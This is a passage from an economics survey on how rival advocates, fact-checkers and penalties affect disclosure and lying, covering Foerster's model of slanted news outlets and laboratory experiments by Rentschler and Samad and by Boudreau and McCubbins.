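At a slightly higher cost, 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent never shows anything, the supporter again shows weak evidence, and the judge does as well as with the supporter alone. Both costs are high, more than a third of the value of moving the judge from certain rejection to certain approval. Litigation may sometimes be that expensive, but posting a document online costs a politician far less.

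### Detection before and after the ruling

A cost of hiding evidence, like Vaccari's cost of lying, can represent the chance of discovery multiplied by the punishment. It describes a fine that comes years later, like Honda's, better than a search that turns up a document during the trial. Unlike Vaccari's cost, it is a fixed sum, the same for trivial and decisive evidence.

Suppose in the illustration that a search uncovers half of whatever the supporter hides, in time for the ruling and with no penalty. If the search finds the evidence, the judge believes the same thing as if the supporter had shown it. If it finds nothing, the supporter's silence looks less suspicious than before. The cut-off therefore rises from 33% to 39%, and the supporter hides about 262 pieces of evidence instead of 225. The search finds 131 of them, so the judge is better informed overall even though the supporter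 is less open. This resembles Min and Ederer's result that a better detector can lead a lone advocate to lie more. Adding an opponent would not change the new cut-off, because the supporter and the judge still agree there. One side's openness encourages the other's only when there is a penalty for hiding evidence.

By the same reasoning, a detector that exposes only the opponent to a penalty for hiding evidence would make the opponent show more. The supporter would show less if showing evidence is costly for the supporter, and the same amount if neither showing nor hiding is costly. The supporter would show more only if hiding is already costly on that side too, so it seems unwise to punish one litigant's concealment and expect the other to show more as well.

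Kartik and colleagues point out that their analysis also covers a single advocate and a judge who has another independent source of information. A fact-checker who brings new evidence would then affect the advocate as a rival does, and where showing evidence is costly, free outside information could leave the judge worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) reaches a more encouraging result when the advocate can falsify at a cost. Better outside information makes falsifying less attractive, because the advocate expects it to undo part of any false impression.

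### When both advocates hold the same evidence

Two separate tests of a project may well be independent, but opposing parties in a lawsuit often know about the same documents. Kartik and colleagues therefore also consider advocates who, if they find anything, find the same piece of evidence. With no message costs, each of two opposed advocates then hides strictly more than they would as the only advocate. When both are silent, the judge must allow that the opponent may be hiding evidence favourable to the project, so the supporter's silence counts less against the project.

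In the illustration, the supporter's cut-off would rise from one third to one half. The judge's squared error would still be lower than with the supporter alone (0.188 against 0.204), because the side that the evidence favours shows it whenever it has found it. But for some decisions, a judge would prefer to hear only one advocate. When hiding is punished and both sides have the same evidence, adding a rival could either increase or reduce disclosure. The result that punishment and rivalry together encourage openness therefore depends on the two sides having separate evidence.

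Sanesi and Vaccari find that when both sources are certain to know the truth and can prove it for free, competition never hurts the judge, whichever equilibrium the parties reach.

*Strategic communication with reporting costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2019) shows that the problem returns when proof is costly. In the model, two parties both know a number between 0 and 1, and either can pay to prove it. The judge wants the ruling to be as close as possible to that number, while party A wants a low ruling and party B a high one. If neither party reports the number, the judge makes a default ruling.

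If reporting costs each side 0.05, A reports only when the truth is more than 0.05 below the default, and B only when it is more than 0.05 above, so everything in between stays hidden. These hidden facts are the most common ones, because the default lies in the middle of what the judge thinks likely. In one of Emons and Fluet's examples, which has a bell-shaped prior centred on 0.5, facts between 0.45 and 0.55 are never reported, and these make up about 34% of all cases.

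The judge can do better by refusing to hear B. The judge then takes A's silence as a sign of a high number, the default rises to 0.68, and A pays the reporting cost to prove any number below 0.63. Only about 12% of cases remain hidden, and the average squared error drops from 0.00028 to 0.00020. Barring B in effect puts the burden of proof on A. At a reporting cost of 0.10, however, the judge does better hearing both.

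In another of the paper's examples, a better-informed opponent can increase the judge's error. All numbers are equally likely, A always knows the truth and pays 0.2 to report it, and B reports for free but doesn't always know. The more often B knows, the more B's silence suggests a low number, and the less reason A has to pay to prove that the number is low. The judge's error keeps growing until B knows the truth about 94% of the time. The judge should refuse to hear B unless B knows it at least 98.7% of the time.

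### Advocates who care only about winning

Kartik and colleagues' results also depend on payoffs that rise in proportion to the judge's belief that the project is good. Without message costs, a rival makes no difference as long as an advocate always prefers a higher belief to a lower one. With costs, the direction of the rival's effect can reverse. Suppose a supporter's payoff is minus one divided by the judge's belief, so it falls steeply as the judge becomes nearly certain the project is bad. When hiding is costly, this supporter hides more as the other side reveals more.

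Even the benchmark without costs does not cover an advocate who simply wins or loses, as in the small game with two detectors. Suppose the judge approves a project only if she thinks it is at least 60% likely to be good. The supporter's evidence would leave her at 45%, compared with 33% after silence. A lone supporter loses either way and has no reason to show the evidence. If an opponent's silence would double the odds that the project is good, the judge would be at 62% with the evidence and 50% without it, so showing it could win the case. Here a rival draws out evidence even without costs.

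### Do people expect others to come round?

The mechanism relies on advocates anticipating how new information will change a judge's mind. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) tested this kind of prediction online with 603 people. Participants first estimated the chance that a statement was true, such as that rhino horn consists of the same protein as hair and nails. In the main treatment, 202 of them then saw the starting estimate of a group of earlier participants and predicted the group's average estimate after a signal that was accurate either 65% or 90% of the time.

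When the two starting estimates differed, participants expected the others to move towards their own view, by about 12 percentage points with the weaker signal and 17 with the stronger one. They expected little or no average change when the estimates were about the same. This supports the claim that people expect information to bring others closer to them.

Participants paid much less attention to the quality of the signal than the theory predicts. The stronger signal had an effect in the predicted direction only when the starting estimates were more than about 34 points apart, and it had almost no effect for politically charged statements. The main reason was that participants expected others to underreact to the difference between good and poor evidence.

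In the illustration with a cost of 0.1, the supporter and the judge disagree by only about ten to twelve points at the cut-off. In that range, Agranov and Detkova's participants expected people to react much the same way to a poor source as to a good one. An advocate who thinks this way might show more evidence when a rival is present, but how much the rival reveals would make little difference. The participants were predicting strangers' reactions to a neutral signal, though, and a trial lawyer who has watched many judges change their minds may predict reactions better.

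## Slanted news outlets and readers who check for themselves

A reader who doubts a news story can look up the original source or see what other outlets report. Checking takes time, so the chance that a false story is caught depends on how many readers think it is worth the effort. *A theory of media bias and disinformation* (Foerster, 2023) models slanted outlets whose readers face this choice. Every reader in this model can check the story in front of them, whereas a professional fact-checker had to choose between two politicians.

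### Outlets, readers and the price of a check

Suppose a medical treatment either works or doesn't, and 1,000 readers must each decide whether to take it. Their initial estimates of the probability that it works are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A correct choice is worth 1 to a reader. One outlet, the promoter, wants everyone to take the treatment, and another, the critic, wants everyone to refuse it.

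In Foerster's numerical example, both outlets receive accurate news about half the treatments and no news about the rest. An outlet can lie by inventing a story when it has no news, or by reversing the news it has. It can also conceal unwelcome news by publishing something irrelevant, such as gossip. The promoter always reports good news about a treatment, and either conceals or reverses bad news. The critic does the opposite.

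Each reader follows one outlet. After seeing a story, a reader can pay 0.2, a fifth of the value of a correct choice, to learn what the outlet knew. As in Levkun's model, a check can therefore confirm a story as well as expose it. Readers never investigate an outlet's silence, so they never catch concealment.

When a reader catches an outlet lying, the outlet loses reputation with that reader in proportion to how far the story had shifted the reader's belief. The parameter β measures how much the outlet cares about this loss compared with persuading readers. With two rival outlets and β = 4, each outlet invents stories on 9.6% of the treatments for which it has no news, and neither ever reverses real news.

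### When checking is worth it

If a reader follows the promoter and thinks each of 1,000 treatments has a 10% chance of working, they expect real good news about 50 (half of the 100 that work) and invented good news about 48 (9.6% of the 500 with no real news). A favourable story is therefore about as likely to be real as invented, and it raises the reader's belief that the treatment works from 10% to 56%.

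A reader who trusts all 98 stories takes every treatment and chooses correctly about 55 times, because the 50 real stories and about 5 of the 48 invented ones concern treatments that work. A reader who checks takes only the 50 treatments with real news and chooses correctly about 93 times. Checking therefore adds about 38 correct choices, or 0.39 per check, which is almost twice the cost of a check.

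| Belief before the story | Belief after the story | Right without checking | Right after checking | Gain from a check | Worth 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% | 81% | 98% | 0.17 | No |
| 10% | 56% | 56% | 95% | 0.39 | Yes |
| 40% | 88% | 88% | 92% | 0.04 | No |

The reader who started at 2% would refuse the treatment even after reading the story, and would probably be right to do so. The reader who started at 40% finds the story convincing enough to act on. A check is worth most to a reader who started at about 8%, because the story leaves that reader at exactly 50%. Under Foerster's formulas, the promoter's readers check if their initial belief is between 2.4% and 19.6%.

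These readers check stories that go against their beliefs because such stories could change their choice, not because they dislike the news. They would gain nothing from checking a story that agreed with them, since it would leave their choice unchanged.

### Why moderates read the other side

A reader at 40% leans towards refusing, so the only useful thing to learn is whether there is real good news. The promoter always reports good news and seldom invents it. The critic conceals good news, so the critic's silence could mean good news or no news. This reader expects to choose correctly 79% of the time by following the promoter and 71% by following the critic.

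The reader who thinks the treatment has a 10% chance of working would refuse it whatever the critic published, and would be right 90% of the time. If this reader instead follows the promoter and checks its stories, they are right 95% of the time, at an average cost of about 0.02 per treatment. Only the 24 most sceptical and the 24 most enthusiastic of the 1,000 readers follow the outlet that shares their view.

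This sorting limits what an outlet can gain by lying. An invented story from the promoter wins over the 304 readers between 19.6% and 50%, who believe it without checking, but another 172 check and find the lie. The story had shifted the belief of the reader at 10% by 46 points, so with β at 4 the promoter's loss from that reader equals about 1.8 persuaded readers. Over all 172 checkers, the loss equals about 304 persuaded readers, which exactly offsets the gain. If the promoter lied less often, a story would persuade more readers and fewer would check it, so the promoter would gain by lying more.

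Without the critic, all 1,000 readers would follow the promoter. Those between 50% and about 68% would take the promoter's silence as a sign of hidden bad news and refuse the treatment, so an invented story would win them over too. At the same rate of lying, each invented story would gain the promoter 482 readers instead of 304, with no greater loss of reputation. Foerster finds that at β = 4, a lone promoter publishes a favourable story about every treatment, whatever the news.

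In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, a source's penalty for misreporting is fixed in advance. Here the penalty comes from readers' checks, and a rival outlet makes that penalty matter more by drawing away readers whom the lie would have persuaded. No reader has to see the outlets contradict each other.

### Does a rival lead to more checking?

Readers learn nothing about the treatment from a lone promoter's stories, because it always reports good news. Still, 20% of its audience checks what the promoter knew. These are the 200 readers who put the treatment's chance of working between 40% and 60%. With a rival, 172 of each outlet's 500 followers, or 34%, check a hostile story. Rivalry therefore raises the detection rate, although readers check less overall. If half the treatments work, they make about 100 checks per treatment instead of 200, because hostile stories are much rarer than the lone promoter's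 good news.

The next table gives each reader's chance of choosing correctly, as that reader sees it, averaged over all the readers.

| Outlets | Checking impossible | Checking costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter alone | 75.0% | 79.5% |
| Promoter and critic | 75.0% | 86.6% |

If nobody can check, both outlets lie whenever it suits them, and readers keep their initial beliefs. Checking raises accuracy by 4.5 points with one outlet and 11.6 with two, so detection and rivalry are complements for accuracy. They are also complements for honesty, because at this value of β checking doesn't make a lone promoter lie less.

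With β at 6, a lone promoter also lies much less, inventing stories about 11% of the treatments without news. Checking then adds about 8 points with one outlet and 12 with two, and a rival slightly increases the number of checks, so the complementarity is weaker but remains.

Adding a rival improves nothing if outlets care too little about their reputations. In Foerster's example, both outlets lie at every opportunity when β is below about 2.98. Just above that value, each invents stories about roughly 28% of the treatments without news and reverses none.

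These results describe the equilibrium with the least lying, which Foerster selects because it seems a natural focal point. Other equilibria can exist. In one example with a single outlet that is biased half the time, the outlet, when biased, invents stories at a rate of 24% in one equilibrium and 62% in another.

### Readers who follow both outlets

In an extension, Foerster lets readers follow both outlets for a small extra cost. If the promoter reports good news and the critic reports bad news, the reader can conclude there was no news and both are lying, because each outlet would have hidden real news that favoured the other. If the promoter reports good news and the critic is silent, the story is more likely to be real, and the reader can act on it without checking.

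These readers hear a rival outlet instead of checking stories themselves, which makes everyone else worse off. With an extra cost of 0.002, only about 20 of the 1,000 readers follow both outlets, but the rate of invented stories rises from 9.6% to 11.8%. This happens because an invented story now reaches a few more people who might believe it, and fewer of those people check it. The extra lying leads some other readers to check, so the total number of checkers barely changes.

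### A neutral outlet and echo chambers

Adding a neutral outlet that always tells the truth removes the reason to check anything. Readers who would have followed the promoter and checked its stories can get the same information from the neutral outlet without checking. Once these readers leave, nobody is left to catch the promoter or the critic lying, so both lie whenever it helps them. Their stories then carry no information, and every reader whose choice depends on the news follows the neutral outlet.

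Even truthful news wouldn't change the decisions of the remaining readers. Suppose the news is right only 80% of the time. Real good news would then raise a reader's belief from 15% to 41%, and the reader would still refuse the treatment. The news can't change the decision of anyone who starts below 20% or above 80%, which is 400 of the 1,000 readers. They follow the outlet that agrees with them and hear only its lies, as in the echo chambers that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described.

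This makes no reader worse off, and moderate readers gain. When the news is always accurate, as in the main example, the echo chambers disappear and readers choose correctly 87.5% of the time, slightly more than the 86.6% with two slanted outlets. However, the echo chambers depend on a tie-breaking assumption. Readers whom the news can't sway have no reason to prefer one outlet to another, and Foerster assumes that they pick the one that confirms their beliefs most often.

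The result also requires readers to know which outlet is neutral. If they thought it might secretly be biased, moderates could keep checking its stories while the most convinced readers stayed in their echo chambers.

### Cheaper checks

If the price of a check fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the two rivals in the example would invent stories about 2.3% of the treatments without news instead of 9.6%. The number of readers willing to check would also fall, from 344 to about 281, because there would be fewer lies to find.

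Lying can't disappear, because readers who expected only the truth would stop checking. Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, also finds that checking depends on expecting lies, in a model with a single advocate who doesn't know how hard a check will be for the judge. As checks become almost effortless, the judge verifies nearly every claim, but advocates with the weakest cases still lie. The detector in Dziuda and Salas's model runs whether or not the judge suspects anything, so some claims there can be completely truthful.

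In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), advocates with the weakest cases copy the precise claims of those with the strongest, and the judge inspects these claims at random. According to Shaver, the value of what the judge learns equals the cost of inspecting, so the benefit comes from the lies that inspection deters. In Shaver's own model, what the judge learns is worth more on average than the checks cost, and in some cases checks reveal more when they also deter lying. Readers in Foerster's model differ in how much they stand to gain, so many also benefit directly from checking.

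### What the model takes for granted

Everyone in the model knows how often the outlets lie and uses that knowledge without error. Real readers may neglect to check even when checking would be worthwhile. If half of the readers who should check in the example believed the stories instead, the outlets would lose half as much reputation. An outlet would then gain more than it lost from an invented story at any rate of lying up to one half, so the outlets would no longer limit their lying.

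Foerster notes that only one in four Europeans verified information from online news sites in 2021, which fits the model's prediction that a minority of readers check. The figure doesn't show that those who checked were the most uncertain readers or that they checked hostile stories. Foerster also cites a study of the 2016 American election in which people who visited untrustworthy websites almost never saw fact-checks of what they had read. In the model, readers who never check put no pressure on an outlet to be honest.

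The model mostly leaves out people's preference for news that agrees with them. Foerster acknowledges that this preference would reduce the number who follow outlets hostile to their views. Rivalry helps here by leading moderates to follow the other side's outlets, so its benefit could be much weaker in practice. However, Foerster cites evidence that a significant share of conservative American voters consult liberal outlets, and vice versa.

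The outlets' aims are also fixed, with the promoter wanting people to take the treatment whatever its readers would like to hear. An outlet that depends on subscriptions might instead tell readers what they already believe. In a 2005 model by Mullainathan and Shleifer, outlets slant the news because readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Foerster counts it among the models in which competition can do harm.

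## A laboratory test that crosses competition with fact-checking

Foerster's result that checking and rivalry reinforce each other comes from a model whose readers never miscalculate. Rentschler and Samad (2026), in *Reducing misinformation on social media*, tested both checking and rivalry on 201 students at Utah State University. Some students played with one sender and others with two, and some in each group had a fact-checker. Comparing the four combinations shows whether a fact-checker helps more or less when the sender has a rival.

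### Paying for accuracy

A computer draws a red or a blue ball with equal probability, and nobody sees it. A sender, who stands for a news outlet, buys an accuracy between 50% and 100%. Accuracy of 50% is free, 70% costs $1.60, 80% costs $3.60 and 100% costs $10. The computer then sends the judge a message naming a colour, which is true with the probability the sender bought. The judge, who stands for a social media user deciding whether to share a story, sees the message and its accuracy and chooses whether to endorse it. The judge earns $10 for endorsing a true message and loses $10 for endorsing a false one. The sender earns $10 for an endorsement whether or not the message is true.

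The sender doesn't know the colour, so a false message in this game is an error, not a lie. The closest thing to honesty is how much the sender spends to avoid errors.

In the competition treatment, two senders buy accuracy at the same time and the judge can endorse at most one message. In the fact-checking treatment, the checker deletes a false message 25% of the time. The sender must then choose and buy a level of accuracy again, and the computer draws a new message. The judge knows about this procedure but never sees a deletion. A fourth treatment combines the two changes. About 50 students played 20 rounds in each treatment, with new roles and partners each round. One randomly chosen round determined their pay.

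### Why checking lets a sender spend less

A judge who dislikes risk wants better than even odds before endorsing a message. In the base treatment, with one sender and no checker, judges endorsed 12% of messages with 50% accuracy, 44% of those with 60% and 90% of those with 70%. So 70% is a reasonable guess at the typical judge's threshold, qB. A lone sender should then buy exactly 70% accuracy, since buying more costs money without making that judge more likely to endorse the message.

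With a checker, the judge should give a message some credit for having survived, as the judge does with an unflagged claim in Min and Ederer's model. If the checker deletes a false message with probability p, the judge should accept an accuracy of

(1 − p) · qB / (1 − p · qB).

With qB at 70% and p at 25%, this accuracy is about 64%. Out of 1,000 messages, roughly 636 are true and 364 false. The checker deletes 91 of the false ones, and 70% of the remaining 909 are true. The judge therefore sees messages as reliable as before, while the sender's expected spending falls from $1.60 to about $0.82, including the cost of replacing deleted messages.

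In this model the sender gets the whole benefit of the checker, because the judge remains indifferent between endorsing and not endorsing. In Rentschler and Samad's example, checking gets more expensive as the checker covers more messages, and everyone's combined welfare is highest when the checker covers about 17% of them. The gain is the money the sender saves on accuracy.

### Why competition works like an auction

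When two senders compete, the judge should endorse the more accurate message, provided it reaches the threshold. Both senders pay for their accuracy but only one can earn the $10, so this is what economists call an all-pay auction. Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, explains that nobody can settle on a fixed bid because it is better to bid high when the others bid low, and low when they bid high. If one sender always chose 80%, the other would choose 81% and win. The bidding would climb towards 100%, where accuracy costs as much as the prize. A sender would then do better to choose 50% and spend nothing.

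In equilibrium, the senders choose at random so that every accuracy they use earns back exactly its cost on average. An accuracy of 80% costs $3.60, so a sender who chooses it has to win 36% of the time, and one who chooses 90% has to win 64% of the time. With a threshold of 70%, each sender gives up and chooses 50% in 16% of rounds, and chooses between 70% and 100% in the rest. The average accuracy across all rounds is 81%.

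Rentschler and Samad's prediction that adding a checker will make competing senders less accurate, because the lower threshold extends the range of useful choices downwards, doesn't follow from their model. When the threshold falls to 64%, the senders' choices above 70% hardly change, but they give up about half as often, since a cheap message now has some chance of an endorsement. Average accuracy is slightly higher, at about 82%. Rentschler and Samad's formula for the average leaves out the senders who give up, although the proof in an earlier version, Samad and Rentschler's *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), includes them. Even without them, the formula gives a higher average when the threshold is lower.

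### What the students did

The predictions in the table assume a threshold of 70%. The endorsement rates come from the 2023 version, and the judge's approximate gain is calculated from them.

| Treatment | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy chosen | Rounds with an endorsement | Endorsed messages that were false | Judge's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70% | 74.3% | 83% | 24.8% | $4.20 |
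| Checking | 64% | 75.4% | 79% | 18.5% | $5.00 |
| Competition | 81% | 81.1% | 90% | 17.6% | $5.80 |
| Both | 82% | 78.7% | 92% | 15.7% | $6.30 |

Competition made senders more accurate (p < 0.001), and the average was almost exactly what the auction model predicts. This match is closer than usual. Sheremeta's review of contest experiments concludes that people commonly bid more than theory predicts, though most predictions about the direction of effects hold up.

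At the average choices in the table, a lone sender spends about $2.40 a round, while two competing senders spend about $7.70 between them, half of it on messages that the judge can't endorse. The extra accuracy earns the judge only about $1.60 more, so competition makes the group as a whole poorer, as it did in the Trento experiment.

Checking did not make a lone sender more accurate (a difference of 1.1 points from the base treatment, p = 0.386). The share of false endorsements fell by 6.3 points, mostly because the checker deleted false messages. Deleting a quarter of them would alone reduce a false share of 24.8% to about 19.8%.

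### Do the two instruments overlap?

Checking alone cut the share of false endorsements by 6.3 points, and competition alone cut it by 7.2. Together they cut it by 9.1 points, less than the 13.5-point sum of their separate effects. Adding the checker reduced the share by 6.3 points when there was one sender but by only 1.9 when there were two. Detection and rivalry are therefore substitutes by the definition in the first section.

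Some of this overlap arises because competing senders produce fewer false messages, so the checker has fewer to delete. If senders had been as accurate with a checker as without one, the checker would have lowered the false share under competition from 17.6% to about 13.8%, a drop of just under 4 points, compared with 5 for a lone sender. The actual share was 15.7%. The difference of about 2 points could be due to competing senders being less accurate when there was a checker, or just to chance.

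The combined effect of competition and fact-checking is 4.4 points smaller than the sum of their separate effects, but this shortfall could well be due to chance. Its standard error, calculated from the number of endorsements in each treatment, is about 4.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from the two effects overlapping by 13 points to their reinforcing each other by 4. The judge's gains show the same pattern. The checker adds about 80 cents a round with one sender and 50 cents with two, but the standard error of that 30-cent difference is about 75 cents.

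Rentschler and Samad report that the combined treatment did not differ significantly from competition alone (p = 0.521) or from checking alone (p = 0.328), and conclude that combining the two may add little benefit. But the comparison with competition alone is also compatible with an extra benefit of 8 points, larger than the effect of either instrument by itself. The true uncertainty is probably greater than these p-values imply. Treating every endorsed message as a separate observation gives almost the same p-values, but each student played 20 rounds and met the same pool of people throughout a session, and there were only 13 sessions.

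### Two p-values for one comparison

The evidence on the senders' choices is a little stronger, though Rentschler and Samad report it inconsistently. For the gap in accuracy between competition alone and the combined treatment, they report a p-value of 0.012 in the text but 0.189 in a figure note. In the text, 0.189 is the p-value for the comparison between the combined treatment and checking alone.

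Rentschler and Samad probably swapped the two p-values in the text, which make a gap of 2.1 points significant and a gap of 3.4 points insignificant, although the groups are about the same size. A regression on each student's average choice, in the appendix of the 2023 version, also suggests a swap. Its standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.16 for competition alone against the combined treatment, and about 0.02 for the combined treatment against checking alone.

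The paper's abstract states that fact-checking adversely affects investment in accuracy under competition, but with a p-value of 0.16 or 0.19, the experiment doesn't establish that. The more relevant test for substitution is whether the checker's effect on accuracy differs between one sender and two. In the 2023 regression, checking raised a lone sender's accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered competing senders' accuracy by 2.0. The difference between those effects is 3.5 points, with a p-value of about 0.07. This is suggestive, and it is the experiment's best evidence that detection and rivalry are substitutes in getting senders to invest in accuracy, but the model doesn't explain it.

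### Judges who kept their standards

In theory, a lone sender can spend less when there is a checker because the judge becomes less demanding. The students acting as judges didn't become less demanding. With a checker, they endorsed messages with an accuracy of 60% or less somewhat more often and messages above 60% somewhat less often, but none of the differences were statistically significant. A regression on all the treatments also showed no sign that checking changed how judges responded to accuracy.

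The experiment was not well suited to finding such a change. The threshold should fall from about 70% to 64%. Students mostly chose multiples of five, so 65% is the only common choice that a judge should reject without a checker and accept with one. The instructions also explained the deletions but not what they implied for a message that got through, so students would have had to work that out themselves.

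Still, if judges ignored the checker, a lone sender had no reason to buy less accuracy, which would explain the averages of 74.3% and 75.4%. The cancellation in Min and Ederer's model also depends on the judge trusting unflagged claims more. Here the deletions helped because the judges did not reason that way, and a judge who reasoned better would have given the sender more room to choose lower accuracy.

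Competition raised the judges' standards, which the theory doesn't predict. In the base treatment, judges endorsed all 65 messages that had an accuracy of 85%. When there were two senders and the better message had an accuracy of 85%, they endorsed a message in only 71 of 77 rounds. Rentschler and Samad suggest that having several sources to choose from makes people more discerning.

But judges overlooked a more useful benefit of having two sources, which is that they could check whether the two messages about the same ball agreed. If each message has an accuracy of 80%, the two name the same colour 68% of the time, and when they do, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A judge who endorsed only when the messages agreed would earn $6 a round on average, the same as a judge who always endorsed one, but only 6% of the endorsed messages would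 be false instead of 20%. The students were equally selective whether or not the messages agreed.

Rentschler and Samad's model also leaves out agreement, since its judge considers only which accuracy is higher. The experiment therefore measures how a rival affects a sender's spending, but not most of what a judge could learn by comparing two accounts.

### Rivals who are not opponents

The two senders in this experiment compete for the judge's attention, like two newspapers with one reader. Neither has a stake in the answer, because a sender earns the same $10 for a message saying "red" as for one saying "blue". The senders choose at the same time and never see each other's messages, so they can't deliberately contradict or rebut each other.

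In the small game, competition and fact-checking were complements at low detection rates, mainly because a flag on one advocate proved the other right. In this experiment, the judge can't see the checker's deletions and so learns nothing from a message that the checker caught. A visible deletion would have revealed the colour of the ball for certain. An experiment with visible flags might well give a different answer about whether competition and fact-checking overlap.

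The success of competition also depends on the judge seeing each message's exact accuracy. This gives senders the kind of commitment that Min and Ederer assume, because a sender can't promise 90% and deliver 60%. If accuracy were hidden, senders who met each judge only once would have no reason to pay for it, even with a rival, and would choose 50%. A checker that deleted 25% of false messages would still help a little, since 57% of the remaining messages would be true. To raise that to 70%, the checker would have to catch about 57% of false messages. Readers seldom know how often a news outlet is wrong, so competition and fact-checking could easily rank in the opposite order outside the laboratory.

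Senders lose very little by being caught in this experiment. For a sender with an accuracy of 70%, there is a 7.5% chance that the checker will remove a message and the sender will pay another $1.60, so the expected penalty is about 12 cents. The sender also gets a new message, whereas in most of the models above an advocate who is caught loses the ruling. The judge never learns that the sender was caught, so the sender has no reputation to lose, unlike the politicians whom Pagella Politica named. Rentschler and Samad expect that competition and checking would both improve accuracy more if the same senders and judges met repeatedly.

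They also assume people want to share only what is true, though they acknowledge that many share what they think others want to see. For such people, a sender's accuracy would matter less, and so would competition over accuracy.

The comparison between the two instruments is uneven as well. The competition treatment doubles the number of senders, while the checker catches only one false message in four. The 2023 version suggests that subjects may have found this chance too small to matter, and proposes a checker that works half the time. That would be a much stronger test of the theory, because a lone sender would then need an accuracy of only about 54% to satisfy a judge with a threshold of 70%. If senders do exploit a checker, the drop from the base treatment would be easy to see.

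## Competing experts before a mock jury, with and without verification

Rentschler and Samad's senders had no stake in the answer and lost little when a message was deleted. In an older series of experiments, Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins used two senders who wanted opposite things, and varied both the chance of being checked and the penalty for getting caught. *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins 2008) reports the main results, from 324 students at a large American public university.

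### Two experts and a maths problem

Student jurors had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, the American university entrance exam. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. Before each problem, the experimenter drew two other students at random to be the experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the jurors "a" or "b".

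The helpful expert earned 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every juror who answered wrongly. The hostile expert's pay was the reverse. With the usual 11 jurors, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The jurors knew there was one expert of each kind, but not which was which.

On each problem, one expert wants the jurors to say "a" and the other wants them to say "b", much like the supporter and the opponent of a project. Unlike the judge in the small game, the jurors don't know which answer each expert wants. If the experts agree, either the hostile expert has conceded or both have lied. The experimenter drew a new pair of experts for each problem, so nobody could build a reputation. A control group answered the same problems with no experts.

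Other treatments kept this contest and added a deterrent. In some, an expert paid $15, $5 or $1 for making a false statement. In others, the experimenter checked both statements, either every time or only when a die came up 1, 2 or 3, and replaced any false one with the truth. The jurors knew the chance of a check but weren't told when a statement had been replaced. In some versions, an expert also paid $1 or $2 if a check found a lie.

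### Verification as a ground for trust

The design comes from Arthur Lupia and McCubbins's book *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), which asks how citizens who know little about politics can learn from people who know more. In their model, a listener gains nothing from a speaker who seems likely to have opposed interests. Shared interests make a speaker worth believing, but so can outside conditions such as a penalty for lying or a chance that the claim will be checked. If the penalty is large enough, the speaker never lies, and a higher chance of a check reduces what the speaker can expect to gain from a lie.

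Boudreau's (2007) doctoral dissertation, *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart*, which McCubbins supervised, extends the argument to two experts. A hostile expert whom all the jurors believe gains $5.50 by lying and loses $5.50 by telling the truth, so only a penalty above $11 is certain to deter the lie. Of the three penalties, only the $15 one is that large. The model predicts that jurors will ignore both experts if nothing deters them from lying.

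### Competition alone

An earlier analysis in the dissertation, based on 144 students, counts the statements directly. With competition alone, the helpful expert told the truth on 10 of 12 problems and the hostile expert on 3 of 12. There were between one and three problems on which both told the truth.

The jurors earned 19 cents a problem and the control group earned 13 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Boudreau concluded that competition by itself did not help the jurors. The 2008 paper says in its abstract that competition by itself did help, but also reports that it "tends not to help".

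The larger sample gives some support to both statements. Jurors' earnings rose by about 6 cents a problem, which is on the edge of statistical significance. The paper's summary of effects puts the gain in correct answers at 14 percentage points, but this appears to leave out the benefit from problems on which both experts told the truth. The regression that pools all the problems implies a clearly significant gain of about 27 points.

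Much of the gain came from cases where the experts agreed. When both told the truth, jurors were a further 37 points more likely to answer correctly. Jurors seem to have assumed that two matching statements were true, and that assumption was nearly always right, since both experts lied on only two problems in this treatment. Judges in the Trento experiment also benefited from agreement in this way.

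Boudreau and McCubbins write that competition "induces enough truth telling" for jurors to improve. But the experiment had no treatment with a single expert, so it can't show that a rival made anyone more honest. Even with a rival, the hostile expert lied roughly three-quarters of the time.

### What the penalties and checks added

The next table gives results for every treatment in which the experts made bare statements. The honesty rates are rounded estimates from the paper's regression, and they are close to the dissertation's direct counts where the two overlap. The last column gives the rise in a juror's chance of answering correctly compared with the control group, which had no experts. That group's chance was about 39%, lower than guessing would give because a blank counts as not correct.

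| Treatment | Hostile expert told the truth | Rise in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | 20% | 27 |
| $1 penalty | 80% | 51 |
| $5 penalty | 90% | 50 |
| $15 penalty | 90% | 56 |
| Half of problems checked | 25% | 23 |
| Half checked, $1 if caught | 80% | 46 |
| Half checked, $2 if caught | 65% | 40 |
| All checked | 45% | 54 |
| All checked, $1 if caught | 95% | 58 |
| All checked, $2 if caught | 100% | 60 |

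The helpful expert told the truth at least 97% of the time in every treatment with a penalty, so the middle column also shows roughly how often both experts told the truth. In the dissertation's counts, both told the truth on 11 of 12 problems with the $15 penalty and on all 12 when every statement was checked and a lie cost $2.

Verification without a penalty for lying did little to make the experts more honest. When the experimenter checked every problem, the hostile expert still lied more than half the time, and the jurors did well only because they never saw the lies. When the experimenter checked half the problems, neither the experts' honesty nor the jurors' accuracy differed significantly from competition alone.

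Adding a $1 charge to the 50% check raised the hostile expert's honesty from about 25% to 80%, although it made a lie only 50 cents more expensive on average. Financial self-interest alone can't easily explain this. Suppose jurors who hear a disagreement earn 13 cents each, as they would without experts, and jurors who hear an agreement believe it. The hostile expert loses about $1.40 by lying and $5.50 by conceding. Lying saves about $4, so only the $5 penalty should deter it, yet the $1 penalty worked nearly as well. Perhaps students took any charge as a sign that lying broke the rules, or perhaps they didn't think a few dollars was worth lying for. A professional witness with a large fee at stake might respond differently.

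The differences among the penalties are too small to interpret. The regression covers 492 statements in 11 treatments, or about 22 pairs of experts per treatment. It would also be odd if experts really were less honest when a caught lie cost $2 than when it cost $1.

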